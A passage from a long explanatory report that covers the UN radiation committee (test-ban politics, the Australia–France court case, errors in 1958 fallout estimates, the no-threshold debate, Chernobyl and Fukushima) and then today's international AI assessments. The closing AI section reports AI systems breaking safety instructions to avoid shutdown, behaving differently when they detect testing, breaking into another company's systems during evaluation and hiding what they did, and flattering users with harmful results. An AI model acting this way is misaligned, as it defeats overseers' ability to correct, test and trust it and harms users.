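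Burma's fear proved wrong, since none of the three signatories resumed atmospheric testing. Ceylon's prediction was accurate, as American underground tests continued until 1992. To win over the Senate, Kennedy had promised to continue them "vigorously and diligently". The Atomic Energy Commission exploded a device under Nevada on the day the treaty hearings opened and two more on 13 September, one with a reported yield of a megaton.

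The National Security Archive (2003) credits the treaty with easing worldwide anxiety about fallout. This benefited public health and public confidence, but it also deprived opponents of underground testing of their most widely heard argument. They now had to base their case on the arms race, a subject on which UNSCEAR had no authority.

### Australia takes France to court

France refused to sign the treaty. It tested in the atmosphere at Mururoa Atoll in the Pacific every year from 1966 to 1972 except 1969. On 9 May 1973 Australia, which had allowed British tests on its territory in the 1950s, sued France at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. It asked the judges to protect it from further tests while they considered the case.

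Australia based its request on a claimed right to decide for itself whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation, not on proof that French fallout had made anyone ill. It also argued that no judgment or payment could remove radioactive material once it had landed.

UNSCEAR's reports supplied much of the scientific support for Australia's case against France at the International Court of Justice. In its request to the court, Australia called the reports "collective statements of scientific facts" and pointed out that both countries had belonged to the committee from the beginning, so France could not easily dismiss them as the work of its opponents.

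Besides the 1962 conclusions, Australia quoted the 1966 report, in which the committee wrote that any irradiation of a population was genetically undesirable and that damage would grow with the accumulated dose. Australia also listed the General Assembly's repeated calls for an end to testing, the latest of which had passed in 1972 by 105 votes to 4. The UN Conference on the Human Environment's *Nuclear weapons tests* records that governments meeting in Stockholm that year condemned nuclear tests after taking UNSCEAR's reports into account.

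France denied that the court had jurisdiction and did not appear. In an earlier diplomatic note it had pointed out that Australia's own radiation advisory committee had found no danger to health from the French tests.

On 22 June 1973 the judges decided by 8 votes to 6 that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory until they had ruled on the case. They said that the information before them, including UNSCEAR's reports from 1958 to 1972, did not exclude the possibility of irreparable damage. This was a low standard of proof, suited to a temporary order. Under it, uncertainty about small doses, which the American delegate had stressed in the First Committee in 1958, counted against the country doing the testing.

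France tested again that summer and in 1974, then announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. In December 1974 the court held that the dispute no longer existed, so it never ruled on whether the tests were lawful or how much harm the evidence showed. The next year France moved its Pacific tests underground.

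## Have the committee's early estimates and its authority held up?

By 1975, when France moved its tests underground, scientists could check the assumptions in the 1958 working paper against two decades of fallout measurements and thirty years of medical records from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Several of those assumptions proved wrong. The experts had thought debris stayed in the stratosphere about eight times as long as it does. They had probably overestimated hereditary harm and had left out most of the cancers. Governments still treat UNSCEAR as the main authority on the subject, but critics dispute its findings on nuclear accidents and question its independence.

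### How long debris stayed in the stratosphere

The working paper assumed that debris stayed aloft for an average of ten years and mentioned other estimates of roughly 5 to 14. UNSCEAR's 2000 review of the whole period of atmospheric testing, *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, put the average at 1.1 to 1.3 years. The Czechoslovak delegate was therefore right in 1959 that debris was coming down faster than UNSCEAR thought.

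The error raised the dose estimates because it inflated the experts' figure for strontium-90 in the stratosphere. They put it at 15 millicuries per square kilometre, but with a stay of 1.2 years their method would have given about 2. They therefore believed that most of the strontium-90 from past tests had yet to fall, when most of it had already landed. With the shorter stay, their equations give about two-fifths of the original strontium dose for each year of testing.

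Fast fallout also brought down material that the experts had expected to decay on the way. About a third of the zirconium-95 that landed had come from the stratosphere. It loses half its radioactivity in about two months, so almost none would have survived ten years there. While the tests were going on, zirconium-95 gave people more radiation from the ground than caesium-137 did. The working paper included only a rough allowance of 0.5 mrem for short-lived fallout from the lower atmosphere.

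Another assumption was nearly right. The experts had doubled the world average to allow for heavier fallout where most people live. UNSCEAR's later figures for the main years of testing imply a factor of about 1.8.

### Doses from fallout

UNSCEAR needed details of past nuclear tests to recalculate the doses, but the United States, the former Soviet Union, Britain and France published lists of their tests, with dates and yields, only in the 1990s. UNSCEAR's count of atmospheric tests rose from 423 to 543, with a total yield of 440 megatons. For many large tests, it still had to guess how much of the energy came from fission. It estimated that Chinese tests were the main source of new strontium-90 in the northern hemisphere from 1968 to 1988.

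The world's average annual dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts (11 mrem) in 1963 and had fallen below 0.006 millisieverts by the 1990s. *UNSCEAR 2000 sources of ionizing radiation* gives the average dose from natural sources as 2.4 millisieverts a year, so fallout added about 5 per cent in its worst year. The natural figure is more than twice the 100 mrem (1 millisievert) the experts used in 1958, mainly because it includes the dose from radon gas in the lungs.

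In 1958 the experts expected the dose to the reproductive organs to level off at 5.3 mrem a year after about a century of testing at the 1954–58 rate. The average whole-body dose reached twice that within five years, partly because 1961 and 1962 were the two heaviest years of testing by total yield, which nobody could have predicted, and partly because the debris came down quickly. The quick fallout also explains why the dose dropped soon after the 1963 treaty.

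UNSCEAR put the dose commitment from all atmospheric tests at 3.5 millisieverts per person. Most of this comes from carbon-14, which will deliver tiny doses for thousands of years. The 1958 experts left carbon-14 out of their totals but warned that it might outweigh everything else. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has suggested that it might be better to stop adding up doses once the yearly amount becomes insignificant.

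### Leukaemia and other cancers

The working paper assumed that each rem to the bone marrow would cause 23 cases of leukaemia per million people, or 52 if the risk lasted for life. In 2007 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the private body that recommends exposure limits, used a figure equivalent to about 42, based mainly on data from the atomic bomb survivors. The main estimate was therefore too low by almost half, while the lifetime estimate was higher than the later figure. The experts had assumed that the risk would end after 15 years, but some excess leukaemia among the survivors persisted for decades.

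The much larger error was to leave out other cancers. Leukaemia appeared within a few years of the bombings, but tumours of the lung, breast, stomach and other organs usually took far longer, so there was little sign of them in 1958, only thirteen years afterwards. By 1977 the survivor studies covered about thirty years, and UNSCEAR treated cancer of all kinds as the most important late effect of low doses on the people exposed. The ICRP's 2007 estimate for all cancers, weighted for severity, is equivalent to about 550 cases per million people for each rem, more than ten times the figure for leukaemia alone.

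### Hereditary harm

The experts put the doubling dose for mutations at 10 to 100 rem; a larger doubling dose means less hereditary harm. Doctors have since examined more than 70,000 children of bomb survivors without finding a clear increase in malformations, stillbirths or early deaths. James Neel and colleagues used such data in 1990 to estimate a doubling dose of about 340 to 450 rem for radiation received gradually.

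UNSCEAR was more cautious and used about 100 rem in its 2001 review of hereditary effects, based on the natural mutation rate in humans and experiments on mice. In 1977 it had written that studies of people could not settle genetic risk by themselves. A small effect could be present in the survivors' children without showing up in the statistics. A 2021 reanalysis by Yamada and colleagues did find slight increases in malformations and deaths around birth, most of them too uncertain to rule out chance.

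UNSCEAR's later estimate of the doubling dose is at the top of the 1958 range, and Neel's is well above it. The low end, which Soviet scientists favoured and which produced the most alarming estimates of genetic harm, now looks much too pessimistic.

### Did the stated uncertainty cover the errors?

| Assumption | 1958 working paper | Later estimate | Effect of the error on estimated harm | Did the stated range cover it? |
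|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stay in the stratosphere | 10 years (others: 5 to 14) | 1.1 to 1.3 years | Too high for strontium, too low for short-lived material | No |
| Leukaemias per million people per rem | 23, or 52 with lifelong risk | About 42 | Too low | Yes |
| Other cancers | Not counted | More than ten times the leukaemias | Much too low | No |
| Doubling dose | 10 to 100 rem | 100 rem, or 340 to 450 | Too high | Only at the edge |
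| Hereditary cases per million people per rem | 43 to 1,710 | About 20 in the first two generations | Probably too high | No, though the 1958 figure covers all generations |
| Carbon-14 | Calculated separately, left out of totals | Most of the dose commitment | Too low | Yes, in the separate calculation |

Putting the later figures into the working paper's formulas gives a rough idea of the effect of these corrections. For a year of testing at the 1954–58 rate, leukaemias among people on a milk diet would fall only from 820 to about 600, because the higher risk per rem partly offsets the lower dose. Hereditary cases would fall from a range of 1,140–45,600 to a few hundred. Other cancers would add at least a few thousand cases. The total would still be within the 1958 range, but only because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

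The committee's ranges worked best where scientists already disagreed, such as on how long the leukaemia risk lasted. They did not account for mistakes that nearly all the experts shared, such as the belief that debris stayed in the air for at least five years.

### Is there still no safe dose?

The linear no-threshold assumption has stronger support now than in 1958, when the committee wrote only that the smallest doses "perhaps" harmed those exposed. Among the bomb survivors, deaths from solid cancers (all except blood cancers such as leukaemia) rise roughly in proportion to dose from about 10 rem upwards. At lower doses, any increase is too small to distinguish clearly from chance variation. About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers, so a group of 100,000 would have about 20,000 such deaths, and that total would vary by about 130 through chance alone. The ICRP estimates that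 a dose of 1 rem to each person in the group would add about 55 cancers.

Larger studies help somewhat. In 2023 Richardson and colleagues reported on 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, most of whom had received small doses over many years. Death rates from solid cancer rose by about half for each 100 rem, with no sign that the effect disappeared at low doses. UNSCEAR reviewed the biological evidence on how radiation leads to cancer in its 2020/2021 report. Given what is known about mutations and damaged chromosomes, it found good reason to keep using a no-threshold model in radiation protection. It does not regard the exact relationship between dose and cancer risk at very low doses as proven.

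Some opponents argue that cells repair small amounts of damage so well that low doses are harmless. Others believe in hormesis, the idea that low doses are good for people. In 2015 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work, received three petitions asking it to abandon the linear assumption, largely on these grounds. The NRC refused in 2021, finding no compelling evidence for hormesis.

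On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold assumption and the rule that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). According to Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, the order described both as lacking a "sound scientific basis". As part of an effort to expand nuclear power, Trump also asked the agency to consider fixed limits instead.

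The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the assumption in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a proposed rule published in July 2026. It found no alternative model ready for use and no scientific agreement on a threshold. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem. That is well below the 5 rem a year that American rules allow nuclear workers.

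But the NRC proposed to drop ALARA, the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". The principle goes back to the ICRP's 1959 advice to keep doses as low as practicable. It follows from the linear assumption, under which every reduction in dose does some good. The NRC argued that operators and inspectors had come to treat "reasonably achievable" as "possible", at great cost for little benefit. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a rule requiring people to drive as far below the speed limit as is reasonable, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

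Under the proposal, the general dose limits would stay the same, though the NRC could allow higher ones case by case. Operators would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who might receive more than 0.5 rem. When doses were below the 5 rem limit, operators could argue that further protection was too expensive. As an example of a reasonable cost, the NRC gave $5,200 for each person-rem avoided. At the ICRP's risk estimate, that comes to about $9.5 million for each cancer prevented, though any such calculation depends on the linear assumption.

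The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accused the agency of bending to political pressure even while it confirmed the science. Katy Huff, of the University of Illinois, had warned in January that loosening the rules without new evidence would not speed up nuclear power (American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026)). The pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance also backed the decision to keep the linear assumption, in comments McGuire published for the group, but raised concerns about other parts of the proposal.

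The science leaves much of the policy open. The NRC accepted that small doses probably do some harm, but decided that operators need not always reduce them. Its critics accept the same science and would spend more on protection. AIP reported that speakers at an earlier NRC meeting expected final rules in November 2026, but the agency had apparently not issued this rule by early December.

### From fallout to all radiation

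UNSCEAR has outlasted the problem that governments created it to address. By 1977 it was also estimating doses from nuclear power, medical treatment, radioactive consumer products and human activities that raise exposure to natural radiation. UNSCEAR (2008) describes its task as broad reviews of all sources of ionising radiation and their effects on health and the environment. The 1955 mandate was broad enough to allow this wider work.

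Medicine is now the largest artificial source of radiation exposure. In its 2020/2021 report, the committee estimated that doctors and dentists carry out about 4.2 billion radiological examinations a year. These give an average annual dose of 0.57 millisieverts per person worldwide, about five times the dose from fallout in 1963. The report also covers Fukushima, radiation exposure at work and the biology of low doses. More recent reviews cover second cancers after radiotherapy and the public's exposure from all sources.

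The committee grew from fifteen members to twenty in the 1970s, when West Germany, Indonesia, Peru, Poland and Sudan joined. The People's Republic of China, whose data the Assembly had barred in 1955, joined in 1986. Six more countries joined in 2011 and four in 2021, bringing the total to 31. Each government still appoints its own representative, with advisers.

The secretariat moved from New York to Vienna in 1974. Its few professional staff are attached to the UN Environment Programme. They organise the annual session and, with outside experts, draft the technical papers that the national delegations discuss and revise. The committee still runs no laboratories and depends on published research and on data from governments.

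UNSCEAR still sets no limits. It estimates exposures and risks, the ICRP recommends limits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) turns the recommendations into international safety standards. National regulators then decide what to adopt. The United States largely adopted the ICRP's 1977 recommendations, but when the ICRP later lowered its limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the 5 rem limit.

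This arrangement protects UNSCEAR from some political pressure, because it never has to say how much risk is acceptable. But the separation is less complete among the people involved. Rolf Sievert, who spoke for Sweden in the 1958 debate, chaired the ICRP at the time. Dan Beninson of Argentina ran UNSCEAR's secretariat in the 1970s and later chaired the ICRP. Representatives of the ICRP and the IAEA attend the committee's sessions. Agreement among the three bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

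### Scientists from the nuclear establishment

Many of UNSCEAR's members work for national radiation protection agencies, regulators or nuclear research centres. The current chair, Sarah Baatout, comes from Belgium's nuclear research centre. Critics argue that people whose employers promote or license nuclear technology are unlikely to emphasise its dangers, and that members of the public exposed to radiation have no seat on the committee.

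Defenders reply that most specialists in radiation doses work in such institutions, and that the committee reaches agreement among governments with very different interests. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. The committee also publishes its evidence at length, so outsiders can check it.

UNSCEAR's position on low doses is the best evidence against outright capture by the nuclear industry. Many in the industry would welcome a threshold below which radiation is officially harmless, since most routine exposures would fall under it, but the committee has declined to endorse one. The committee could still have a subtler bias, because specialists who share a training and a profession may ask similar questions and overlook the same things, as the experts of 1958 did, even when their governments disagree.

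### Chernobyl and Fukushima

After the 1986 reactor accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, UNSCEAR attributed two main kinds of illness to radiation. Acute radiation sickness affected 134 plant and emergency workers, 28 of whom died within months. By 2005, more than 6,000 people exposed as children or teenagers had developed thyroid cancer, a large share of them because of radioactive iodine in milk, and 15 of the 6,000 had died. The committee found some signs of increased leukaemia and cataracts among clean-up workers, but no convincing evidence of other radiation-related illness in the general population.

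Other estimates are far higher because they include cancers that nobody can observe directly. In 2006 Cardis and colleagues used risk models to predict about 16,000 deaths from cancer across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 the same year. UNSCEAR declined to forecast deaths among people who had received low doses because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable.

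Critics complained that readers would take a few dozen confirmed deaths for the full toll of the Chernobyl accident. This is a fair criticism of how people have used the findings, since the linear assumption implies thousands of further deaths that would be undetectable among millions of ordinary cancers. UNSCEAR's count is consistent with such forecasts because it includes only confirmed deaths. The committee's membership did not help its credibility, since Belarus and Ukraine, two of the worst affected countries, joined only in 2011, twenty-five years after the accident.

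In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. In its 2013 report, UNSCEAR predicted no discernible rise in radiation-related illness among the public, and it reached the same conclusion with more data in its 2020/2021 report. Doctors' groups, including affiliates of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, objected that the committee had relied too heavily on figures from the Japanese authorities and the plant's operator.

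The sharpest dispute is over thyroid cancer. Fukushima prefecture offered ultrasound scans to everyone who had been 18 or younger at the time, and doctors found many more tumours than they expected. In 2015 Tsuda and colleagues calculated that the rate was about thirty times normal and attributed the increase to radiation. UNSCEAR concluded that the sensitive scans had found small tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for years or forever.

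UNSCEAR has the better case. The tumours appeared sooner than after Chernobyl and were rare in the youngest children, who are the most sensitive to radiation. Scans in three Japanese prefectures far from the accident also found abnormalities at similar rates. But officials measured the thyroids of only about 1,100 children in the first weeks, before the short-lived iodine decayed, so most dose estimates come from models. As with fallout in the 1950s, the lack of early measurements allows distrust that later analysis cannot fully remove.

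### When can anyone blame radiation?

A rule that UNSCEAR set out in 2012 underlies both disputes. A doctor can attribute an illness such as radiation burns to exposure in a particular patient after ruling out other causes, but cannot do this for a cancer, because cancers generally carry no mark of what caused them. Scientists can attribute extra cancers in a population to radiation only if the increase is large enough to stand out from normal variation. The committee generally does not consider this possible for long-term exposure at about the level of natural background radiation.

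The committee distinguished this from estimating future risk, which it accepted as useful for planning protection even where nobody can detect the harm. But it advised against multiplying very low doses by very large populations to predict numbers of illnesses, as the 1958 working paper had done for fallout.

Critics see the rule as a way to treat undetectable harm as no harm. It also sets a standard that no individual with cancer can meet when seeking compensation. Defenders reply that claiming a specific number of deaths from doses near the natural level would suggest knowledge that nobody has. A government can still compensate people based on probability, as the United States does for some cancers among people who lived downwind of the Nevada tests.

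Both sides have a point, but the rule has changed what it means when UNSCEAR does not report harm. In 1958 the committee warned that radiation might do appreciable damage to large populations before anyone could identify the cause. It now often reports that it expects no "discernible" increase in illness. The two statements are compatible, since harm can be real but too small to discern, but readers who don't know the technical meaning of "discernible" will probably find the second far more reassuring.

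## How are today's international scientific reports on AI produced?

Two international groups now review the evidence on AI for governments, much as UNSCEAR does for radiation. A team of writers led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Both groups summarise other people's research, and much of the evidence they need belongs to the companies that build AI systems.

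### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They wanted a common account of general-purpose AI: systems, such as chatbots, that can do many kinds of task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one representative. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025).

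These nominees cannot block anything. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The more than 30 writers use the comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content. Bengio, as Chair, has ultimate responsibility for it.

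Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They had no veto either, but the acknowledgements list their names and not the changes they asked for.

The published procedure does not provide for a vote or a dissenting note. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any contributor or any government. Where experts disagree, the writers can describe several possibilities. For example, they considered it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. For the 2026 edition, they also used scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Readers learn the range of credible views, but not how many experts hold each one.

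The United States is not among the 29 countries, although most of the leading AI companies are American. The nominees only advise, so the United States missed a chance to comment, but its absence did not delay publication.

The team also issues short "Key Updates" between editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025, *International AI Safety Report*) published the second in November 2025, three months before the full report. The updates are meant to keep decision-makers informed between the main reports, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. A yearly report goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 the team estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and by July the UN panel put the number using conversational AI at more than a billion.

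Bengio and colleagues made the 2026 edition narrower than the first, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. They did this partly to avoid duplicating the work of the new UN panel, which has a much wider remit.

### Resolution 79/325

The idea for the UN panel came from an advisory body to the Secretary-General, António Guterres. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that this body spent nearly a year studying international discussions of AI and concluded that they lacked a scientific basis. Governments agreed in September 2024 to set up a panel, but then had to negotiate how much control they would have over it.

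Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in those talks, describes them in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the findings. Countries agreed much more widely on keeping the large technology companies at a distance.

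The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), contains these main rules:

- The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the United Nations.
- The Secretary-General invites applications from anyone and recommends 40 names, which the Assembly then appoints.
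- The panel synthesises existing research in one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may add briefs on particular subjects.
- It may not deal with military uses of AI.
- The UN supports the panel from existing resources, and any donations must be public.

The resolution gives the panel no right to obtain information from companies or governments. It also contains no rules on how members should write reports or settle disagreements. Oweke says that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text.

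At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments decide the rules of procedure and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and each cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel can publish every year because no government has to approve its text, but it had to invent its own procedures while writing its first report.

### The vote of February 2026

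More than 2,600 people applied. Guterres recommended 40 of them after a review by two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

The United States demanded a recorded vote on the list. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American delegate calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Star Tribune reports that the United States also would not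 cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it thought the selection had not been transparent.

The panel can neither make nor recommend rules, so the objection to regulation makes more sense as a worry about what others would do with its findings. The complaint about the selection is stronger, because the Secretary-General drew up the whole list and the Assembly voted on it as a single package. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. It could not vote against that nominee alone, so it abstained.

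Britain voted in favour but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. The panel includes two Chinese members and two Americans, even though the US government voted no. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

### What the panel found

The members had less than five months between their appointment and publication. They elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio therefore leads both international assessments.

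In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, had risen from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. AI agents are systems that plan and act with little supervision, and the length of software tasks they could complete was doubling every four to seven months. The panel found no reliable method for keeping highly autonomous agents under control. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

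Much of the text is about who controls AI and who benefits from it. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China had 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. AI still served most of the world's 7,000 languages poorly, sometimes dangerously so. One translation system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

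The panel also described harm that had already happened. It linked chatbots that flatter and agree with their users to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. It cited an estimate that people had used AI to make sexualised images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries.

### How the panel handles uncertainty

The panel mostly expresses uncertainty in ordinary words. It wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without giving a probability. A reader cannot tell whether the members meant a chance of one in five or one in a thousand, or whether they agreed.

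It was more informative where it put conflicting results side by side. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15 per cent in occupations exposed to AI, relative to others. Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel took the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, rather than averaging the two results.

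A separate chapter lists seven subjects on which the panel could not yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether time saved on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive;
- the overall effect on employment;
- how far AI helps terrorists and other private groups to make biological or chemical weapons;
- the energy, water and materials that AI uses over its whole life cycle;
- the effects of the global supply chain, from mining to the disposal of hardware;
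- whether the many existing laws, standards and voluntary codes work;
- the long-term effects on individuals and societies.

Some of these gaps will close only with time, since nobody can observe the long-term effects of a technology that is a few years old. Others exist because nobody has agreed on how to measure something or required companies to report it, as with energy use.

The panel calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments need evidence to act well but may be too late by the time they have it. The panel did not tell governments how to resolve it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work.

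The members did not keep to this strictly. They wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and that human oversight of AI agents needs to be measurable. They described a permanent UN forum for developers, governments and scientists as a "promising option". These passages are closer to advice than to a summary of research, though they contain no specific law or limit. The co-chairs also spoke more strongly in public. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high.

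The panel described its text as a "broad consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, considered this a serious weakness. They argued that the panel is supposed to document disagreements as well as consensus, but had smoothed them over and had not explained how it reached its conclusions or chose its priorities. They asked the panel to publish its method, present competing views where members disagreed, and use consistent terms for the strength of the evidence. One of the critics, Dignum, had served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

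Their criticism is fair. A panel of 40 people from such different fields must have disagreed about catastrophic risk, and governments would have learned something from knowing how. The panel had little time, which partly excuses the omission, and it can still describe the disagreements in its first comprehensive report in 2027.

Tucker and colleagues also questioned the panel's funding. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology industry, but the panel had not published the amounts or its members' declarations of interest. They did not regard this as evidence that anyone had captured the panel. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Resolution 79/325 obliges members to disclose their conflicts of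 interest but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, so outsiders have trouble judging such claims.

### The Geneva dialogue

The panel presented its findings on 6 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day UN meeting in Geneva that the same resolution had created. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries.

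The European Union's representative called for independent science that governments could trust as a starting point, and warned of a race to the bottom. The United States took part despite its vote in February, but sent a White House adviser rather than a minister. She spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (gaining the ability to use and develop AI) first, while most other groups put safety first.

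The meeting's chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, saw four areas of emerging agreement. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise for development, the need to close divides in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international co-operation. The panel's warnings about losing control of AI agents are not on the list. The list is the chairs' own summary, not a negotiated text, but it suggests that delegates found the panel's findings on inequality easier to agree on than those warnings.

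Specialists who discussed the summer's meetings later in July were divided, according to Tanner and colleagues. Some thought the panel had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety as well as capacity-building. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract and saw no clear next step.

### Where the evidence comes from

Published research makes up most of the evidence in both assessments. The UN panel cites more than 380 sources, including journal articles, preprints and studies by international organisations. It took many of its figures on capabilities from two research groups, Epoch AI and METR.

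The panel also relied on the *International AI Safety Report*, which it cites for the evidence dilemma and for several statements about testing. Besides Bengio, panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf also worked on the 2026 edition, as senior advisers. The two assessments agree on many risks, but because of this overlap a government should not count them as two separate confirmations.

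Companies provide the evidence that is hardest for outsiders to replace, because only the developer can study a new model before its release, see its training data or observe how millions of people use it. The panel wrote that developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share". Without the kind of independent assessment used in medicine and aviation, confidence in a model's safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

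Companies publish a good deal. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 of them issued or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. But the companies set the danger thresholds in these frameworks themselves, and most such measures are voluntary. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel criticised this self-assessment, then relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its own claims about capabilities.

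Outside testers provide a partial check. By mid-2026 an American government centre had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before their release. In June President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access. Neither arrangement requires anyone to share the results with the international assessments.

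Brief access is also becoming less useful. Both groups of experts found that models could increasingly detect when someone was testing them, so a model could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Researchers can look for signs of deception in the model's internal workings, but for most commercial systems they can do so only if the company gives them access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

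In the autumn of 2026, two developers gave some outside evaluators this kind of deeper access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had received access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

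In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI, 2026). Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Both have daily access, but METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, while a bank cannot send away its examiners, who represent a regulator with legal powers.

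Redaction has a legitimate use, since a report might otherwise reveal how to bypass a model's safeguards or steal the model. But the company under examination decides what to remove, and readers cannot check whether it removed a passage for security or to avoid embarrassment. The right to ask for a delay also matters, because a finding published a few months late could miss the panel's yearly report.

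Even so, these arrangements are better than what the panel described in July. An evaluator who can see internal records is much more likely to notice that a company has left something out, and Anthropic cannot suppress METR's conclusions altogether. The UN panel and Bengio's team benefit only indirectly, by reading what the evaluators publish.

### From September 2026 to the 2027 dialogue

The panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), says the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel's more serious concern was that current training methods can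 lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

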